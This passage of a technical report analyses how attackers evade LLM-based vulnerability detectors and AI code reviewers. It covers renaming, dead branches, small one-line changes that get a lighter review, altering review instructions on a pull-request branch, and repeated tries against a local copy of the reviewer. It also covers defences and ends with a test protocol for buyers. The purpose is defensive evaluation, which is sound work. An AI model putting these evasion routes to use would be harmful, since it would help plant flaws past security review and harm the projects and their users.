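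They then ran the search again on the fine-tuned model and attacked it with the new strings, so the attack adapted to the defence.

| | Original model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion by a comment | 42.0% | 0.2% |
| Evasion by a discarded preprocessor block | 99.0% | 0.0% |
| Evasion by an unused macro | 65.5% | 16.9% |
| Evasion by a branch that never runs | 86.7% | 68.2% |
| Evasion by renaming | 43.5% | 89.6% |
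| Complete resistance | 0.13% | 3.88% |
| Vulnerable functions flagged without an attack | 31.0% | 24.7% |

The defence nearly eliminated two attacks but made renaming twice as effective. An attacker would switch to renaming, so complete resistance barely improved. The fine-tuned model flagged only about 1% of the vulnerable functions under every attack, once clean recall is taken into account. The rise in renaming's success rate is much larger than the variation between searches, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

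The near-zero rates for comments and preprocessor blocks may also be misleading. The training set contained attacked versions of vulnerable functions only, all labelled "vulnerable". The model could therefore have learned to treat the fixed wording around the string as a sign of vulnerability, without learning to ignore comments. This shortcut would still have worked against the new attack, which changed the string but kept the wording. Ruling this out would require adding the same comments to harmless functions and checking whether the model flags them.

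Clean recall fell, meaning the model flagged fewer of the vulnerable functions. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the model becoming too ready to answer "vulnerable" when code looks like an attack, but that tendency would raise recall. Without a false-positive rate after fine-tuning, it is impossible to know whether the model became less likely to flag any code or worse at telling vulnerable code from harmless code.

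### Removing what the attacker added

A defender can delete comments before the model sees the code instead of training the model to ignore them. Sun and colleagues removed comments and preprocessor directives, which reduced the success of three of the five attacks to zero, but renaming and dead branches still worked. If those two attacks kept the success rates they had with transferred edits, GPT-4o's complete resistance would rise from 13% to between 50% and 69%. CodeAstra's complete resistance to direct edits could be at most 2.5%, because dead branches alone evaded it 97.5% of the time.

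Cleaning also changed the verdicts on code that nobody had attacked. Llama flagged 8.6% more vulnerable functions without the comments, and Qwen2.5-Coder 32B flagged 5.2% more. For Qwen this was an improvement, because its false-positive rate also fell, from 11.0% to 9.6%, although Sun and colleagues treat the instability as a drawback. Llama's false-positive rate rose from 16.8% to 18.0%. The main risk is deleting preprocessor directives, which in C can define a buffer's size or determine which code the compiler includes. Without them, a detector may lack the information it needs to recognise a flaw.

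Wu and Nita-Rotaru (2026) likewise found in *ALIBI* that prompt instructions gave limited protection against misleading comments. They found that isolating the analysis from comments or filtering them first helped considerably more.

Names are harder to clean, because deleting them would break the program and replacing them all with placeholders would remove useful information. In *Evaluate-and-Purify*, Mu, Xu and colleagues (2025) present EP-Shield, which uses a language model to replace only the suspicious names. It relies on the observation that attacks often choose names no programmer would. They had GPT-4 rate how natural the names in attacked code looked on a scale from 1 to 5, and most of the code scored 1 or 2. They also had it replace the unnatural names with better ones, and kept the results that restored the right answer. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on both tasks.

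EP-Shield cleans code for a separate detector. Mu and colleagues tested it with three older code models (CodeBERT, CodeGPT and PLBART) rather than with large language models. The table shows how often each defence stopped attacks that had fooled the unprotected detector. RNNS is a renaming attack that EP-Shield was not trained on.

| | Four familiar attacks, fine-tuned detector | Four familiar attacks, EP-Shield | RNNS, fine-tuned detector | RNNS, EP-Shield |
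|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 92.2% | 95.9% | 73.0% | 99.5% |
| CodeGPT | 88.5% | 93.4% | 66.0% | 97.3% |
| PLBART | 87.5% | 87.2% | 82.4% | 87.3% |

On familiar attacks, EP-Shield did little better than fine-tuning the detector on attacked code. Its advantage was much larger against RNNS, at least for CodeBERT and CodeGPT. This makes sense if EP-Shield has learned what natural names look like in general, while a fine-tuned detector has learned to handle particular substitutions. RNNS only renames identifiers, so the result does not cover attacks that use comments, macros or dead branches.

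The system can also mistake ordinary code for an attack. With a threshold of 2 on the naturalness scale, it flagged 3.9% of unmodified vulnerability-detection samples as attacked. A threshold of 3 raised this to 7.3%, and a threshold of 4 to 62%. These samples came from the OWASP Benchmark, a collection of artificial test programs on which all three detectors were about 99% accurate before any attack. Names in real projects vary more, so the error rate there could be higher.

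The attacks in these tests targeted the three detectors, not their combination with EP-Shield. An adaptive attacker would look for names that fool the detector and still seem natural. The results give some indication that this might work. For all three detectors, EP-Shield stopped the smallest share of attacks by Beam-Attack, whose names GPT-4 had rated the most natural of the four familiar methods.

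## Evidence from use and what it means for code security review

Developers usually propose a code change as a pull request, which others review before merging it into the project. AI systems now take part in this review on a large scale. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's code reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company by October 2025. Almost all the published figures on such use concern ordinary bugs rather than flaws that authors try to hide.

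### Advice, filter or gate

An AI reviewer's comments can serve as optional advice to the author, clear up problems before a human looks at the change, or determine whether the change may merge.

AI code review tools usually only give advice by default. Anthropic's *Code Review*, the documentation for a product built on its Claude models, explains that findings neither approve nor block a change. Each review ends with the result "neutral", which GitHub treats as a success for any automated step that depends on it. Open edX, an open-source platform for online courses, requires contributors to check suggestions from GitHub's Copilot reviewer by hand and holds them responsible for all merged code.

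OpenHands, which makes coding agents, reports in *The Verification Stack* (2026) that its AI review almost always comes first, so the author can fix obvious problems before a colleague reads the change. The company's mean time to merge has fallen by 58%. GitHub likewise advises developers to run Copilot's review before anyone else sees their code.

Cloudflare, a network services company, uses AI to review its engineers' code before it is merged. According to Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026), up to seven specialised AI reviewers examine a change, and a coordinating model weighs their findings. A critical finding blocks the merge unless a human reviewer comments "break glass" to force an approval. Cloudflare designed the system to favour approval, so it approves changes with a single warning as well as clean ones.

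GitHub has moved in the same direction with an option that lets Copilot's approval count towards the number of approvals a project requires, announced in *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). The option is in preview and off by default. Administrators can limit it to certain file paths, and any new commit cancels the approval. Microsoft's *Using Copilot as a reviewer in GitHub.com* describes Copilot's role as advisory, which is no longer true of projects that turn the option on.

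An AI reviewer's power to approve code changes matters more for security than its power to block them. If its approval is enough to accept a change, any flaw it misses enters the project, whereas a reviewer that can only block leaves a human to approve the change.

A gate also has to check that the review finished. Anthropic's customers can build a gate from the number of serious findings, but a failed review has none, just like a review of clean code, and the result is "neutral" even when a review crashes or times out.

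### What the author of a change controls

Besides rewriting the flawed code, an author can influence a review by keeping the change small. Cloudflare's system sends changes of up to ten lines to a coordinator and one general reviewer, instead of the full set of specialists, unless a file's path suggests security-sensitive code. Deleting the line `if (len > 16) return -1;` from the patched `sum_header` would bring back the overflow, and this one-line change could easily get the smaller review.

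Cloudflare also skips most files whose first lines mark them as generated by a tool. Such rules save money when the authors are honest. A project that accepts code from strangers should base these rules on something the author can't edit, such as the maintainers' own list of generated files.

According to GitHub, Copilot reads a project's review instructions from the branch that contains the proposed change. This lets developers test new instructions before merging them, but it also lets anyone proposing a change alter the instructions used to review it. A human should at least approve every change to the instruction files.

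### Published figures on missed flaws

OpenAI runs its reviewer on every internal pull request. When the reviewer leaves a comment, the author changes the code 52.7% of the time. This figure measures how useful the comments are, so it can't show how many flaws the reviewer missed.

Trębacz and colleagues accept a modest loss of recall in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a noisy tool. They want findings that maximise

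```
P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm
```

Suppose checking a finding takes one hour, the trust lost to a false alarm is worth another hour, and a correct finding saves ten hours. A comment with probability p of being correct is then worthwhile if 10p − 1 − (1 − p) > 0, or p > 18%. A rewrite that lowers the model's confidence from 30% to 10% would suppress the comment. If a correct finding would save 100 hours, the threshold falls to 2% and the reviewer would still post the comment. A reviewer tuned for everyday bugs may therefore report too few security flaws, since missing one can do far more harm than a false alarm.

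OpenAI also measured the reviewer's recall on issues in its own code that people had already confirmed. The reviewer found a large share of the serious ones even with a small computing budget. As the budget shrank, recall fell faster on code written by OpenAI's Codex than on code written by humans. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that this test includes only issues somebody had already identified.

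The same limit applies to OpenHands, which defines recall as the AI reviewer's share of all the suggestions that authors adopted. Suppose a set of changes contains ten flaws, of which the AI reviewer finds four, humans find four others, and nobody finds the last two. Recall would be 50%, although the AI reviewer found only 40% of the flaws. The calculation leaves out the two flaws that everyone missed, which are the kind a hostile author wants to plant.

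A retrospective analysis in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* comes closer to measuring a miss rate, because it starts from bugs that existing checks had missed. It reports that an AI review of every change would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past claude.ai incidents and missed about two thirds. Having escaped those checks, the bugs were probably harder to find than average. Perhaps few of them were security flaws, and nobody had disguised them from the AI reviewer.

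Independent evidence is older and less favourable. Amro and Alalfi (2025), in *GitHub's Copilot Code Review*, submitted seven collections of deliberately vulnerable code to the early 2025 preview version. Copilot made fewer than 20 comments, mostly about spelling and style. It reviewed 878 files of a Wireshark test suite full of memory errors and made no comment. However, submitting hundreds of files in one pull request is unlike ordinary use, and GitHub has since rebuilt the reviewer so that it can explore a project with tools. The result is therefore weak evidence about the version in use in October 2026.

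This study also came closest to testing rewritten code on a deployed product. For some examples, Amro and Alalfi resubmitted code with small syntax changes that preserved its meaning. Copilot made no comments on one web application the first time and seven the second. But they also asked Copilot directly to review the code the second time, and its output can vary between runs, so the rewriting may not have caused the difference. The resubmissions also didn't test evasion, which would require a flaw that the reviewer caught before the rewrite.

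None of these figures is an evasion rate. Field data are missing on how many deliberately hidden flaws reach deployed reviewers and what share get through. These data would be hard to collect, because a successful attack looks like any other approved change until someone finds the flaw. Anthropic advises customers to compare the vulnerabilities caught before merging with those that escape to production. That works reasonably well for accidental flaws, but it counts an escaped flaw only after someone discovers it, and a hostile author tries to prevent that.

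Wu and colleagues surveyed 149 papers and found that measures of robustness appear only sporadically, and that benchmarks rarely cover practical matters such as false positives and large codebases.

### Accidental flaws and the base rate

A programmer who forgets a length check isn't trying to evade the detector and will usually fix the code when the detector flags it. For accidental flaws like this, the detector's average performance on ordinary code matters, meaning how many flaws it catches and how many false alarms it raises.

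Suppose a project receives 1,000 changes, ten of them flawed, and checks them with SySeVR after ZigZag training. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, this detector missed 19.2% of flawed code and flagged 8.4% of harmless code. At those rates, it would catch about 8 of the ten flaws and raise about 83 false alarms (990 × 0.084), so only about one alarm in eleven would be correct. In the experiment, where flawed code was far more common, about 83% of the alarms were correct, as calculated from the published scores.

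If checking an alarm takes ten minutes, checking all 91 takes about 15 hours, or nearly two hours for each flaw found. Many projects would accept that, but these error rates are for single pieces of code, and a change often contains several. If each harmless change has five pieces, and each piece independently has an 8.4% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm per change is 36%, and the project would get about 350 false alarms instead of 83.

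These rates also come mostly from rewritten code. On unmodified code, the hardened SySeVR flagged 2.2% of harmless examples. At that rate, 990 harmless changes would produce about 22 false alarms if each contained one piece of code. This lower rate is a better guide for projects concerned only with accidental vulnerabilities.

### Hostile contributors and repeated tries

A hostile contributor wants to get one particular flaw past the detector and can choose how to write it. The average miss rate describes the attacker's chance of success only if they submit one version without knowing how the detector will respond.

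Suppose that the attacker can submit several versions and needs one to pass. With a 19.2% chance each time and independent results, the probability that at least one of five versions passes is

```
1 − 0.808⁵ = 0.66
```

Real tries are correlated, because every version contains the same flaw and goes to the same model. Imagine that the detector always misses a tenth of all flaws and has a 10.2% chance of missing each version of the others. The average miss rate is still 19.2%, but further tries now help less:

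| Versions tried | Independent results | Correlated results |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 19% |
| 2 | 35% | 27% |
| 5 | 66% | 48% |
| 10 | 88% | 69% |

If every version of a flaw got the same verdict, the chance would stay at 19% however often the attacker tried. All of these figures assume random tries, so an attacker who learns from each rejection could do better.

A project can reduce the number of tries an attacker gets by limiting how often an outsider may request a review, or by sending a change to a human after two rejections. That human should be able to see the earlier alarms. Otherwise the fifth version looks clean, even though the detector flagged the same flaw in the first four.

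The price of reviews does little to limit an attacker's repeated attempts, because the project usually pays. Anthropic puts the average price of a review at $15 to $25, so five attempts would cost the project $75 to $125 and the attacker nothing.

These limits also fail if the attacker can run the same reviewer elsewhere. Copilot is open to individual subscribers, and Anthropic offers a command that reviews changes on a developer's own machine. An attacker can test as many versions as they can afford and submit only one that passed, so the project sees a single attempt. The attacker's copy may have different settings or instructions from the project's reviewer, which may therefore still flag the code, but public projects often publish their instructions.

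### Conventional tools on rewritten code

Conventional scanners also did badly in the 2021 experiment. The next table applies their published error rates to the same 1,000 changes, assuming one piece of code per change.

| Tool | Share of flaws missed | Flaws caught, of 10 | False alarms | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SySeVR with ZigZag | 19.2% | 8.1 | 83 | 1 in 11 |
| Checkmarx | 58.5% | 4.2 | 382 | 1 in 93 |
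| Flawfinder | 77.1% | 2.3 | 622 | 1 in 272 |
| VUDDY | 93.2% | 0.7 | 19 | 1 in 29 |

One change in 100 is flawed. Checkmarx was barely better at finding flaws than picking changes at random, and Flawfinder was worse than random because it flagged a larger share of harmless code than of vulnerable code. VUDDY found few flaws but raised the fewest false alarms.

The results don't show how much rewriting hurt the scanners, because the test set mixed original and rewritten programs and Li and colleagues don't give the scanners' scores on the originals alone. Checkmarx missed 58.5% of the flaws, but it might have missed the same share without any rewriting. The researchers blame general weaknesses in the tools, namely that Flawfinder doesn't follow how data moves through a program and that the rules experts wrote for Checkmarx are incomplete. For VUDDY, rewriting is a likely cause of the misses,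 since it breaks the match with a known copy.

The comparison supports using a hardened model alongside a scanner on this kind of code. It is poor evidence for replacing the scanner, because the model had trained on output from the same rewriting tool used in the comparison.

### What other layers add

Static analysis can look beyond a single function. CodeQL, GitHub's analysis tool, turns a program into a graph and searches it with queries, so it can follow a user's input through several functions to the database query it reaches. Such an analysis could examine every caller of `sum_header` and report any that omits the length check. Amro and Alalfi caution that such tools may struggle with code in an unconventional style, which a hostile author can use deliberately.

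AI reviewers can also look at the rest of the project. When Trębacz and colleagues let a GPT-5 model open other files and run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. This access removes some of the advantage static analysis had over earlier detectors. AI reviewers and static analysis may also now fail on the same code, for example when the missing check depends on a library whose source neither can read.

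Rewriting code affects fuzzing less, because fuzzing tests how a program behaves when it runs. A fuzzer runs the program on many generated inputs and checks for crashes or memory errors. A 40-byte packet overruns the array in both versions of `sum_header`, regardless of the variable names or the loop that copies the bytes. With a tool that checks each memory access, the fuzzer would report the error in both.

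A fuzzer misses flaws that its inputs never reach. An attacker can make a planted flaw depend on one particular eight-byte value, which random guessing would hit about once in 18 quintillion tries. Symbolic execution, which treats inputs as unknowns and solves for values that lead down each path, can find some of these triggers. Neither method readily detects a missing permission check, because a program that shows private data to the wrong user may run without error.

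Human reviewers can ask why a change exists. They notice conspicuous rewriting more readily than natural edits, but they also overlook small changes. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a one-line change that looked routine but would have broken a service's authentication. The AI reviewer flagged it, and the engineer said afterwards that they wouldn't have caught it alone. One success chosen by the vendor doesn't show how often this happens, but it shows that a model can catch something a human misses.

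Multiplying miss rates is safe only if the layers fail independently. Suppose human reviewers miss half of all flaws, independently of the hardened detector, which misses 19.2%. Then 9.6% of flaws (0.192 × 0.5) get past both. An attacker who first gets five tries at the detector has a 66% chance of passing it and, if reviewers still miss half, a 33% chance of passing both.

The failures can also become dependent if human reviewers see the AI's result first. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could start to treat a clean AI review as a guarantee of safety. Copilot now includes in every review an assessment of whether the change is ready to approve, which may have this effect even where its approval doesn't count. If human reviewers miss 70% of flaws instead of 50% after seeing a clean result, the share of ordinary flaws that get past both reviewers rises from 9.6% to 13.4%, and the attacker's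 chance of success with five tries rises from 33% to 46%. For sensitive files, it would be safer for the human to record a verdict before seeing the AI reviewer's.

A detector's false alarms can also weaken human review. Wu and colleagues describe attacks that trigger many false positives to overwhelm the people who check them. The detector can still flag the real flaw, but reviewers may miss that alarm among the false ones.

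Li and colleagues compared only tools that analyse source code without running it. They didn't test a fuzzer or human reviewers on the same rewritten flaws, and the vendor figures don't cover that comparison either. The rates for human reviewers above are therefore invented for illustration. The argument that fuzzing fails differently is based on how fuzzing works, and no measurement of overlap supports it.

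### A test protocol for buyers and evaluators

A buyer can measure much of what the vendors leave out. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), contractors inserted bugs into code, then judged whether a review mentioned them. A buyer can use the same basic method, but a test for hostile code also has to include code rewriting and an attacker who responds to the reviewer.

1. Fix the system before testing it. Record the model version, instructions, tools and any cleaning of the input, and test the whole arrangement that will guard the project. Decide what counts as catching a flaw. A review should get credit only if it identifies the planted flaw, or else a comment on spelling would count.

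2. Collect flaws with proof. Each needs an input or a test that triggers it, and a patched version in which the trigger no longer works. Use private or recent code where possible, so that the model is less likely to have seen it in training. The reviewer should flag the flawed version and leave its patched pair alone.

3. Measure false positives on ordinary changes of realistic size, and set the alarm threshold before the attack begins. Then rewrite harmless and patched code in the same ways as the flawed code, to check whether the reviewer reacts to the style of the rewrite.

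4. Verify every rewrite. It must compile, pass the project's tests and still respond to the trigger.

5. Hold some transformations back. A buyer rarely knows what a vendor trained on, so at least part of the rewriting should come from a different tool or from people who wrote their edits after the model's release. Report familiar and held-out transformations separately, if the vendor discloses which are which.

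6. Give an adaptive attacker a stated number of tries, for example 1, 5, 20 and 100 per flaw. The attacker should see what a real contributor would see, and should attack the complete system, including any vote or scanner. Repeat some reviews on unchanged code to find out how often the verdict varies by itself.

7. Score each flaw by its worst result. Report clean recall, the false-positive rate, and complete resistance for each number of tries. If several layers guard the project, run them all on the same flaws and count those that every layer misses, instead of multiplying separate rates.

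Sample size limits what the results can support. If a reviewer catches 100 flaws and still catches all of them after an attack, the true evasion rate for similar flaws and attacks could be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. With 20 flaws, it could be as high as 14%.

Consider a test of two hypothetical reviewers on 100 flaws, both set to flag 3% of harmless changes:

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
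|---|---|---|
| Flaws caught in ordinary code | 80 | 60 |
| Of these, still caught after 20 tries per flaw | 10 | 40 |
| Complete resistance at 20 tries | 12.5% | 67% |

A company that reviews only code from staff it trusts should choose Reviewer A, which catches 20 more accidental flaws. A public project that merges code from strangers has more reason to choose Reviewer B. But an attacker with 20 tries could still get 60 of the 100 flaws past B, including the 40 it misses anyway, so B's approval alone shouldn't be enough to merge a stranger's change.
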